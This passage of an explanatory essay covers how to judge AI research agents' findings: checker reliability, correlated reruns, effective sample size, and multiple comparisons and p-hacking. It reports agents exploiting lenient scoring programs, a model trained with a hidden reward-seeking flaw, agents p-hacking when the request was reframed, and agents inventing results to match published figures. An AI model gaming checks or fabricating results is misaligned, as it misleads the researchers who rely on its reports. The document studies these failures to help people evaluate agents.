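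The same paper shows how much the measure depends on having a check. One of its models solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it produced at least one program that passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. The researchers then chose one program from each hundred without running the tests, taking the one whose words the model had rated most probable on average. Only 44.5% of those programs were correct. So 100 attempts raised the score by about 40 points when the tests were used to find a correct program, and by about seven when they were not. The model is long obsolete, but the same reasoning applies to any agent.

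No test can identify which reports on naps are correct. A researcher could use pass@k to calculate the probability that at least one run reports an effect, but if the agent sometimes reports effects by mistake, that probability rises with *k* even if naps have no effect.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Rarity becomes important again if the checker sometimes accepts wrong results. Let *r* be the share of runs that produce a correct result, and *f* the share of incorrect results that the checker accepts. If it accepts every correct result, the probability that an accepted result is correct is

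*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

| Share of runs that are correct | Checker accepts 1 in 10 wrong results | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91% |

A checker that accepts one wrong result in 100 is good enough for an agent that is right on 30% of its runs. If the agent is right on one run in 1,000, the same checker will pass about ten wrong results for every correct one. One success in 1,000 runs is therefore enough only if the checker accepts far fewer than one wrong result in 1,000.

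The table also relies on the assumption that the checker's mistakes are random, which may be too optimistic. An agent that keeps trying to raise its score can find the checker's particular mistakes. In the experiments in *Infinity Machine*, agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one round of attempts. The system normally guards against this by using a checker that the agent proposing solutions did not write.

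In three trials, agents did all the work, including writing the checker. The system tested each checker on at least four cases with known answers, and a second agent tried to fool the checker. Another agent, which had never seen the checker, then tested the final solution with its own program. In one trial the score's direction was still wrong, and none of these precautions caught the mistake. It didn't lead to a false discovery, because all three trials only matched existing records, but several checks by similar agents can evidently miss the same error.

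Proof-checking programs are much more reliable. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems, each with a proof in Lean, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Every step of a Lean proof must be written in a formal language, and a small core program accepts a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules, so the reader has to trust that program but not the model. A person must still check that the formal statement is the intended one, as the company noze points out in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

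A correct proof in Lean can still prove the wrong statement if someone translates the conjecture carelessly. In Lean's arithmetic for natural numbers, which has no negative numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a conjecture involving subtraction could become a different and much easier statement. Further successful runs would not help, since every run would prove the same wrong statement. The Jacobian counterexample carries little of this risk because its claim is so short.

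### Rare findings as leads

Most scientific findings can't be checked quickly, but a single success can still be useful as a reason to test the finding properly. *Automating ML for Science* treats its own results this way. Because long runs vary so much, it focuses mostly on whether the best run brings a new insight to the scientific problem, and much less on which agent has the best average.

One of its tasks was to improve a model that predicts how electricity flows through a power grid. Four runs of the same agent reduced the model's error by 64%, 65%, 33% and 29%. The two better runs trained the model directly on how far its predictions broke the physical laws of the grid, an idea the other two missed. A researcher who ran the agent once would have had an even chance of missing that idea.

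A rarer idea came up in a task on forecasting carbon. The original model predicted one time step after another. In one 12-hour run, an agent replaced it with a model that predicts all the steps at once, which cut the error by 35% and made forecasts about 500 times faster. The researchers later gave the same agent and a second one three days each on the task, but neither found the idea again. A rule that accepted only recurring ideas would have discarded this one, even though the researchers had measured the gain on held-out data that the agent never saw.

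Kosmos, the AI scientist whose makers rerun it to explore different avenues, produces leads that have been tested much less. *Kosmos* warns that independent runs may not make the same discoveries. Scientists tried to confirm 102 statements from three Kosmos reports through their own analysis or reading, without seeing the code or papers the system had relied on. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that interpreted the results.

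That last figure matters most for discoveries, which usually depend on an interpretation. A typical Kosmos discovery also combines about 25 claims, and at the average error rate about five of them would be wrong. Accurate statements can also be unimportant. Edison Scientific admits in its announcement of *Kosmos* that the system often pursues statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant results, and that longer runs make this more likely.

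The best evidence for a Kosmos discovery comes from work done afterwards. In one run, Kosmos compared brain cells from young and old mice. It reported that a family of genes becomes less active in certain vulnerable neurons as they age, which might lead immune cells to destroy those neurons. The researchers found the same pattern in another group's data, though the changes were smaller. This replication supports the claim in a way that further Kosmos runs on the original data could not.

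A lead with a 5% chance of being right is worth testing if the test takes less than a twentieth of the effort that a true finding would justify. A researcher can therefore sensibly spend an afternoon on a claim that is probably false, but deciding to test a claim is not a reason to count it as a finding.

Pooling several runs can produce better leads than any single run. Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). Their agent investigated a language model that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden flaw, a tendency to do whatever it believed its training's scoring system would reward. The agent could question the model and inspect its internal workings. Single investigations identified the flaw 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

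If each investigation has a 13% chance of finding the correct answer, at least one of four independent investigations would find it 43% of the time. Pooling many investigations therefore did only about as well as running four and having a perfect judge pick out any correct answer. The agent that combined the investigations had no answer key, so it could pass over a correct report, and the investigations may have shared blind spots. A rare report is still worth having, because an auditor can check for the suspected flaw in new conversations with the model.

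### What can happen and what usually happens

A single success can settle a claim that something exists or is possible. The Jacobian conjecture was a claim about all maps of a certain kind, so one exception refuted it. Similarly, one working program shows that the agent can write one.

One successful run is enough only if the claim is limited to what checking the result can confirm. *Infinity Machine* reports a 44-gate quantum circuit, arranged in six layers, that prepares a state used in error correction. The best published circuit with 44 gates had needed eight layers. A simulation can confirm that the new circuit works, but not that no smaller one exists.

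A claim about how often something happens has to count the failures as well as the successes. OpenAI put the cost of finding its ten solutions at roughly $2,000 in total. Simon Willison pointed out in a blog post, *1st August 2026* (2026), that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. The ten proofs are valid either way, but a mathematician needs that number to estimate the cost of the next solution, which could be $200 or many times more. OpenAI's October release did give the total, about 4,000 problems.

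What an agent can do can differ greatly from what it usually does. If an agent succeeds on 30% of its runs, the chance of at least one success in ten is 97%, while the chance that all ten succeed is about six in a million. Ten runs will therefore probably be enough for someone who needs one proof, but someone who plans to use the agent's first answer every time can expect it to be wrong 70% of the time.

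The three positive runs on the nap survey also show that there is a way of analysing these 2,000 adults in which nappers have lower blood pressure. But the researcher asked about people in general, and one such analysis is very weak evidence about them, since an agent could probably find one even if naps had no effect.

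## Does agreement between runs show that a finding is true?

Ten positive runs on the nap survey can be stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on how independent the runs are. Ten witnesses who saw the same car leave a robbery are more convincing than one, while ten people who read about the car in the same newspaper add nothing to the newspaper's account. Runs of one agent on one dataset fall somewhere in between. To judge what their agreement is worth, a researcher needs to know how often the agent would report the finding if it were true, how often it would report it if it were false, and how far its runs share their mistakes.

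### If the runs were independent

The simplest case is one where the runs share no mistakes. For someone who already knew whether naps lower blood pressure, the result of one run would then be no help in predicting the next. Suppose the agent reports the effect on a share *t* of its runs if the effect is real, and on a share *f* if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed results if the claim is true, divided by their probability if it is false. Each run that reports the effect multiplies the ratio by *t*/*f*, and each run that doesn't multiplies it by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*). For *k* reports in *n* runs, the ratio is therefore

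(*t*/*f*)^*k* × ((1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*))^(*n* − *k*).

A ratio above 1 favours the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The claim's resulting probability also depends on how plausible it was beforehand, which a later section covers.

Three reports in ten runs can be strong evidence for or against a claim. A cautious agent looking for an obscure effect might find it on only 30% of runs when it exists, but report it on just 0.1% of runs when it doesn't. Each report would then multiply the ratio by 300, and each run without a report would multiply it by about 0.7. Three reports in ten runs would give a ratio of about 2.2 million in favour of the claim.

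An agent prone to false positives might report an obvious effect on 90% of runs if it is real and on 30% if it isn't. Three reports would multiply the ratio by 27, and seven runs without a report would divide it by 7 seven times, or by 823,543. The results would then be about 30,500 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true.

Whether most runs report the finding therefore has no special importance. One report in ten runs from the cautious agent would favour the claim by 12 to 1, while six in ten from the eager agent would still count against it by about 3 to 1.

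However, researchers should be suspicious of ratios in the millions. If the cautious agent reported a false finding on 1% of runs instead of 0.1%, the ratio would drop from 2.2 million to about 2,400. Few researchers could tell those two rates apart, because doing so would take hundreds or thousands of datasets known to contain no effect.

### How often agents report effects that aren't there

Liu's simulated stock returns make it possible to measure these rates, because Liu knew which datasets contained a signal. Each agent received 700 months of returns and eight candidate predictors, at most one of which had a real connection to them. The agent could make up to 40 calls to run code or record a model it had evaluated. Then it had to say whether its forecasts would beat the average of past returns. It could also conclude that there was nothing to find.

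Liu made 350 such datasets, 110 of them with no signal. In the 80 with the strongest signal, the true predictor explained 1% of the variance in returns. For comparison, a conventional test checked each of the eight candidates and the past year's average return, with a correction for nine tests. The table gives the share of datasets in which each agent predicted success, or the test detected a signal, and the ratio of the two rates.

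| | No signal | Strongest signal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 2.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 3.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | 1.3 |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% | 7.0 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio for a single positive result. A positive report from Opus favours a signal of this strength by about 2 to 1, while one from Qwen, a much smaller model, provides almost no evidence. The test does better mainly because its threshold is stricter. When Liu adjusted the test to give as many false positives as each agent, the three commercial agents' detection rates for the strongest signals ranged from 10 percentage points below the test's to 11 points above it, depending on the agent and the method of adjustment. All of these differences could be due to chance. Qwen's detection rate was at least 26 points below the adjusted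 test's.

The two methods of adjustment disagreed because, by chance, more of the agents' datasets than expected contained a misleading candidate. In 51% of the 80 no-signal datasets that Liu used for the adjustment, at least one useless candidate looked statistically significant on its own, compared with 39% in a much larger simulated set. Rerunning the analysis on the same data does not remove such a candidate.

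### What one sentence can change

Liu's original instructions let the agents decide how much evidence was enough. In a further experiment, Liu added one sentence telling them to predict success only if they would reject "no predictability" at the 5% significance level, after accounting for every model they had tried. Liu also reran Sol and Terra without the sentence for comparison, so their starting rates differ slightly from those above.

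| | False positives, before and after | Detections, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% |
| Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% |
| Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% |

In the no-signal datasets, 100 verdicts changed from success to something else and none changed the other way. But the agents also missed many more real signals. Some loss was unavoidable, since a stricter standard excludes true effects along with false ones. Opus's loss was about what would be expected from a conventional test. Opus detected 45% of the signals, and a test with the same false-positive rate would detect about 39%. Sol and Terra seem to have become more cautious than necessary, because even a test with a 1% false-positive rate would detect about 25%.

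The added sentence also changes what a recurrence rate means. Suppose Terra reported a signal on three of ten independent runs. Without the sentence, that would be evidence against the signal being real, by about 28 to 1, because Terra would usually report a real signal more often. With the sentence, the same result would be evidence for it, by more than 1,000 to 1. The second figure is very uncertain, since it depends on a single false positive in 110 datasets. Still, the reversal shows that readers can't interpret "three in ten" without knowing the agent's instructions.

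Instructions can also push all the runs towards one answer. In a separate experiment on 160 datasets, Liu told the agents either that earlier research pointed to a real signal or that this kind of forecasting was very unlikely to work. In a third version, Liu didn't mention earlier research. The table shows how often the agents predicted success on the same data.

| | Told it was unlikely to work | Told nothing | Told of a genuine signal |
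|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The encouraging sentence raised the rate even in datasets without a signal. Terra's figures should be treated with some caution, because some of its models exploited repeated sequences in this set of simulated returns. When Liu counted all of those runs in the way least favourable to the result, the gap in rates between the two sentences shrank from 53 points to 42. A researcher who mentions a promising earlier study in the instructions can therefore expect more positive runs, and the extra agreement comes from the instructions.

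Asking the agents how confident they were also added little to what their yes-or-no verdicts already showed. When the commercial agents predicted success, they gave it an average probability of 59% to 69%, but their models beat the simple forecast in only 35% to 48% of cases.

### Why runs share their mistakes

Liu ran each agent three times on 20 datasets without a signal and 20 with the strongest signal. Opus reached the same verdict all three times on 80% of the no-signal datasets, Sol on 85% and Terra on 70%. On the strong-signal datasets, Opus did so on 85%, and Sol and Terra each on 70%. Qwen was much less consistent, at 45% on the no-signal datasets and 15% on the strong-signal ones.

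Opus is wrong on about a third of no-signal datasets. If its runs were independent and each had a 34% chance of error, all three would match on only about 33% of those datasets. They actually match on 80%, which suggests that Opus tends to be wrong on the same datasets each time. That would mean much of its agreement is on false findings.

Shared data is one reason. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines the same problem among human experts, whose opinions are dependent when they draw on the same information. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes a more general version for AI agents that judge whether items are relevant. Suppose the agents see the truth only through a shared representation of it, and their remaining differences are random. Then adding agents can't push the error rate below a fixed floor, unless the representation completely determines the truth. It's also impossible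 to distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one using the agents' answers alone. In the nap example, the shared representation is the 2,000 survey responses, because every run learns about naps only through them.

Runs of one model also share that model's biases. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 50 answers to each question in a set. On hard four-option science questions, the largest version gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, every student who tested the model got a confident wrong answer, even though the students wrote their own prompts.

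Some of this agreement came from the order of the answer options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of them. The model also chose option D about 15% of the time, although D was correct for a quarter of the questions. If a model is biased against D, more samples will repeat that bias and make the majority answer look more certain.

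GPT-4.1 is an old model, but Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of three Claude models but not the most accurate, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. In both model families, answers with more agreement were more often correct, but the relationship was usually weak. The models were answering exam questions, so these error rates don't apply to research agents that can run code and check their work.

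### The effective number of runs

Statisticians have a simple way to discount results that share errors. Run correlation, *r*, measures how strongly runs on the same data share the same error, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. Suppose each run gives a yes or no, with probability *p* of a yes, and every pair of runs has the same correlation. The variance of a single result is *p*(1 − *p*). *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the next steps. The average of *n* runs contains *n* such variances, plus *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rp*(1 − *p*) each. Adding them and dividing by *n*² gives

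*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With independent runs, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The correlated runs are therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten runs count as ten independent runs if *r* is 0 and as one if *r* is 1. For values in between, the effective number of runs cannot exceed 1/*r*, a limit that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives for panels of AI judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

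Liu's breakdown of the variance gives a rough value of *r* for research agents, where *r* is the share of the variance that all runs on one dataset have in common. Differences between runs accounted for 26% of the variance for Opus, 41% for Sol and 46% for Terra, so *r* is about 0.74, 0.59 and 0.54 respectively.

| | Run correlation | Ten reruns are worth | Ceiling for any number of reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
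| Opus | 0.74 | 1.3 independent runs | 1.4 |
| Sol | 0.59 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Terra | 0.54 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

These effective numbers do not appear in Liu's paper, and they are only rough because they follow from an exploratory analysis. Their advantage is that Liu separated the datasets with a signal from those without. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns against mixing the two. A perfectly accurate agent would give the same answer on every run for a given dataset, and a calculation that mixed the two kinds of dataset would count this agreement as shared error.

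Opus gets the least from ten reruns because it has the highest run correlation. If an agent nearly always repeats its first answer, the researcher already knows most of what the next run will show.

### What ten matching runs are worth

The same correction applies to the likelihood ratio. The beta-binomial model, which allows the chance of a positive run to differ between datasets, is a better way to make it than putting 1.3 runs into the earlier formula. In the main experiment, Opus had a false positive rate of 34% and a detection rate of 74%. The table compares the likelihood ratios for independent runs with those for runs with a correlation of 0.74.

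| Positive runs out of ten | If independent | With run correlation 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,000 to 1 against | 3.7 to 1 against |
| 3 | 66 to 1 against | 1.3 to 1 against |
| 10 | 2,400 to 1 in favour | 3.1 to 1 in favour |

A single positive run from Opus favours a signal by 2.2 to 1, and nine more positive runs on the same data would raise that only to about 3 to 1. Three positive runs out of ten would hardly be evidence either way. The exact values depend on the model and on Liu's rough estimate of the correlation, but treating the runs as independent would enormously exaggerate the evidence.

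One positive run on each of two separate datasets would favour the signal by 2.2 × 2.2, or nearly 5 to 1. In this setting, two such runs are stronger evidence than ten unanimous runs on the same data. Another option is to combine the runs' p-values instead of counting positive runs, and a later section covers which rules for doing this remain valid when runs are correlated.

### What averaging removes

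A researcher might instead average the runs' estimates of how much naps lower blood pressure. The variance of that average has two parts:

variance from the data + (variance from the analysis / number of runs).

Only the variance from the analysis shrinks as the number of runs grows. If the estimates varied in the same proportions as Opus's verdicts, the data would contribute 74 units of variance and the analysis 26. Averaging ten runs would reduce the total from 100 to 76.6, and averaging a million would reduce it only to about 74. The average would approach what this agent usually concludes from these 2,000 adults, which would still be wrong if the sample was misleading.

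Averaging is still useful when the analysis itself varies from run to run. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a biology research system that relies on it. After scientists carry out an experiment, Robin can start ten separate analyses of the results and combine them into a consensus. In one study of gene activity, it ran eight analyses and looked for genes that more than half of them had identified. This should remove findings that depend on one run's odd choice of filter, because the other runs are unlikely to make the same choice.

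Agreement between runs can't correct a choice that all the runs make. The research agent Robin proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness, and scientists tested whether it helped retinal cells clear away debris. Robin's analysis found that the drug increased this activity 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The two analyses used different methods to decide which cells to count. If that choice is part of Robin's usual method, ten more runs would repeat the larger figure.

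New experiments test the drug better than further analyses of the old experiment do. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) announced in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the work had appeared in *Nature* with additional validation.

### Do different models help?

If one model's habits are part of the problem, a researcher could give the survey to models from several companies. This should help somewhat, since model families tend to use different methods, as they did when measuring trading volume. But different models also make many of the same mistakes.

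*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Better models may therefore give a researcher less independent evidence, although they make fewer mistakes.

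*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for the effective number of runs to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, whereas independence would imply 99.99%. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not share, but the models still shared them far more often than independence would predict.

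Mixing families reduces the correlation. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, tested 21 combinations of model and prompt and reported an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. By the formula, ten judges from one family would be worth 1.7 independent judges, and ten from different families would still be worth only about 2.5.

Even a small gain in independence can be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel was more accurate than any of its members, although it was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges. But Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, apart from a negligible gain on one dataset. Douven (2026) argues in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that a crowd's value depends on how weakly its members' errors are correlated, not simply on how widely their estimates differ. Douven also cites an earlier forecasting study in which the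 median of 12 language models did about as well as a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions. Crowds of models can therefore work well, but a researcher can't tell whether a crowd will work well from the number of models or companies in it.

Average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from how often each pair of models failed together. The models seem to fail on some problems for a common reason that comparing pairs doesn't reveal, so unanimous mistakes may be more frequent than the effective number suggests. Voting can't find the right answer to such a problem, because no model in the panel has it. However, Chen found that a mixed group of models beat repeated samples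 from one model when the individual models were equally good.

That last condition matters because a more different model may also be a worse one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that both accept a given one is

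*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both models. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving the error rates to 10% instead lowers it to 4.2%. In this example, choosing more accurate models helps much more than choosing more varied ones.

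The experiments had similar results. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

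Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave the models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. A researcher could adapt this to the nap survey by asking some runs to test whether nappers have lower blood pressure and others whether they have higher blood pressure. If both groups of runs usually found support for their hypothesis, the agreement within each group would not be evidence that the hypothesis was true. But passing the check would prove little, because models that reject the true claim and accept the false one never contradict themselves.

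Most of this evidence comes from short questions with an agreed answer. Research agents make dozens of choices and have more room to differ, so their errors may be less correlated than those of models answering exam questions. But that would help only with errors of analysis, since agents from ten different companies using the same survey would still share any errors in its data.

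## How does choosing among many possible analyses create false findings?

An agent that reports one analysis of the nap survey may have tried dozens, and the more it tried, the less the result means. With the usual p-value threshold of 0.05, 5% of tests give a false positive when there is no effect. Suppose the survey covers 20 unrelated health measures and naps affect none of them. If the agent tests every one, the chance of at least one false positive is

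1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

If none of the effects being tested is real, the chance of at least one false positive in 100 independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, is over 99%. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. Tests of related measures, such as blood pressure in the morning and in the evening, tend to produce false positives together, which lowers the chance of getting at least one but doesn't bring it back to 5%.

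The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the chance of any false positive among the 20 tests falls to 4.9%. But a test that would have detected a real effect half the time now detects it only 14% of the time. Methods that limit the false discovery rate, which a later section covers, lose less power. Either way, the researcher needs to know how many tests the agent ran, and a report that describes only the best one omits that number.

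In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities a month (p = 0.019). Even a dataset with nine variables has 36 pairs. If none of the variables were related, the smallest of the 36 p-values would still be 0.019 or lower about half the time. The agent did say that it had searched all the pairs. Without that disclosure, the correlation would have looked like much better evidence.

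### A single test can mislead too

Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that having many possible analyses to choose from can produce false findings even when a researcher runs only one test. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng explain in *ForkSCOPE* (2026) that the p-value is invalid if the researcher chose the test after seeing the data.

Suppose the researcher looks at the nap survey, notices that the difference in blood pressure is larger among men, and tests only the men. A theory about male hormones may be a good reason to do so, but if the difference had been larger among women, the researcher would have tested the women and found a theory for that too. Although the researcher runs only one test, the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, the same as for someone who tests both groups and reports the better result. With ten groups to choose from,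 it is about 40%.

The researcher in this example hasn't cheated and may not even notice the choice. But the p-value depends on the whole procedure, including what the researcher would have done with different data, which the published analysis doesn't show.

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn measured how much such choices increase the rate of false positives. They simulated experiments with no real effect in which the researcher could make four common choices after seeing the results: which of two related outcomes to report, whether to add participants, whether to adjust for gender, and whether to drop one of three conditions. Choosing between the outcomes raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%, and making all four choices raised it to 61%.

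They also ran a real experiment, in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). A song can't make anyone younger. Simmons and colleagues had also recorded many other variables, used a third song and checked the results repeatedly as the data came in. An ordinary paper could have left all of this out.

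A researcher can find out what an agent would have done with different data by resetting it and running it on that data, whereas people can't reliably say what they would have done. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes replaying an agent on resampled versions of the data to detect and correct for the effect of its choices. In the nap example, a researcher could shuffle the blood pressures among the 2,000 adults, which removes any real link with naps, and count how often the agent still reports a link.

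### How agents change the scale

Miao and colleagues ran a hundred analyses for $1.68. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, uses the term "invisible forking" for the version of Gelman and Loken's problem that arises when people analyse data by instructing an AI. A new analysis takes seconds instead of hours, so people try more. The AI keeps no record of earlier attempts unless the user arranges one. And in a conversation, each attempt feels like an improvement on the last, although it is just another draw from the possible results.

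Casual use of agents leaves no record of the analyses tried, but researchers can keep one. Miao and colleagues logged every model their agents fitted, which human researchers rarely do. Such a log helps readers only if the researcher publishes it.

A dissatisfied user can also run the agent again. On Liu's simulated datasets with no signal, Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 34% of the time. If its runs were independent, a user who ran it up to ten times and stopped at the first positive verdict would get one on 98% of these datasets. With the run correlation of 0.74 estimated earlier and the same beta-binomial model, the user would get one on about 51%. Run correlation therefore limits how many false findings a user can get by repeating the same request, but it probably limits them less if the user rewords the request each time, because new wording can lead the agent to a different analysis.

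Researchers sometimes also use the language model to measure outcomes. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) gives the example of researchers who have a model judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a treatment. The researchers can produce a significant effect by changing how they set up the model, and readers cannot tell that effect from a real one. This is p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it reaches significance. Preregistration, or publishing a plan before collecting data, doesn't prevent it here because researchers can try the model before they register.

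Users may not even know which choices they made. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Unknown to the participants, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each of four analytical decisions. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A researcher who works this way could honestly report having made one considered analysis, even though another coin flip would have led to a different one.

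### Do agents p-hack when asked?

Samuel Asher and colleagues tested this in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026). They gave the two coding agents data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, and varied how they described the research and how hard they pressed for significant results. According to Balani and Panda's summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions. When the researchers asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct.

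The agents stopped refusing when Asher and colleagues described the same search as a way to report uncertainty. They then searched systematically through alternative models and reported inflated estimates, with more inflation for research designs that left more choices open. A similarly worded request had changed most of Claude Code's verdicts in Alizadeh and colleagues' immigration experiment. The refusals therefore protect against a user who knowingly asks for p-hacking, but not one who asks for it in the language of good practice.

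Refusals may also depend on the system and the wording. In a small demonstration, Kawahara (2026) gave Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude invented data in which two conditions didn't differ significantly, then asked for a way to make the result significant. Neither system refused. Gemini split the data by gender and found that the difference between the conditions depended on it, which was a new hypothesis. Claude did much the same and also tried age.

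*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a related risk when agents check published work. Under some instructions, the agents had to try alternative defensible approaches and select the one closest to the original result. This raised Codex's accuracy in reproducing the published results from 62% to 74%, while Claude Code's stayed near 93%. An agent that aims for a known number should reach it more often, so the increase isn't reassuring. In at least one case, both agents had correctly said they couldn't complete an analysis, but under the new instructions they invented results, filling the gaps with numbers from the published paper.

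In Balani and Panda's own experiment, the model could not search among analyses. It received a fixed summary of statistical results with one of four instructions, and a second model judged 480 responses. When told to look for any sign of significance, the model never turned a large study with no effect into a positive finding. Under the same instruction, all 30 responses about a study too small to settle the question misdescribed it, mostly as good evidence of no effect. These results fit Asher and colleagues' finding that inflation grows with the number of choices available.

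An instruction to be brutally critical caused a different error. When the data contained a real effect, 29 of 30 responses wrongly cast doubt on it, compared with none under neutral instructions. A researcher who asks a second agent to attack findings should therefore expect it to reject some true ones.

### Searching without being asked

Miao and colleagues found that an agent can reach a preferred conclusion even when nobody asks for one. They chose four disputed questions: whether immigration changes support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good or bad for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria influences body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, short descriptions of a scientist's beliefs. For instance, one scientist thought immigration undermines support for welfare, and the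 other thought it might increase that support. They otherwise told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously, using their best statistical judgment.

Twenty agents worked with each persona, for 160 runs in all. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and reported one. On all four questions, agents with opposing personas reached different conclusions from the same data. In the immigration study, each agent estimated how much support for welfare changed when immigrants' share of the population rose by one percentage point. The two groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey, the gap between those who favoured immigration and those who opposed it was 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced 72% of it.

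According to the logs, the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. They then explored different models, and the gap widened from round to round. One agent with the anti-immigration persona saw a small negative relationship in a simple model and took it as evidence for its view. An agent with the opposite persona saw almost the same number, attributed it to differences between countries, and adjusted for them. Both responses are reasonable, but each agent looked for problems only in results it disliked. When the agents chose one of the hundred models to report, they favoured results that matched their persona, which widened the gap again.

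To test whether the gap could appear without a real effect, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among the countries and survey years. This broke the link between immigration and attitudes, yet the two groups still differed by 0.8 points. A single shuffle can leave a chance pattern in the data, but that pattern would be the same for both groups, so it couldn't explain the difference between them.

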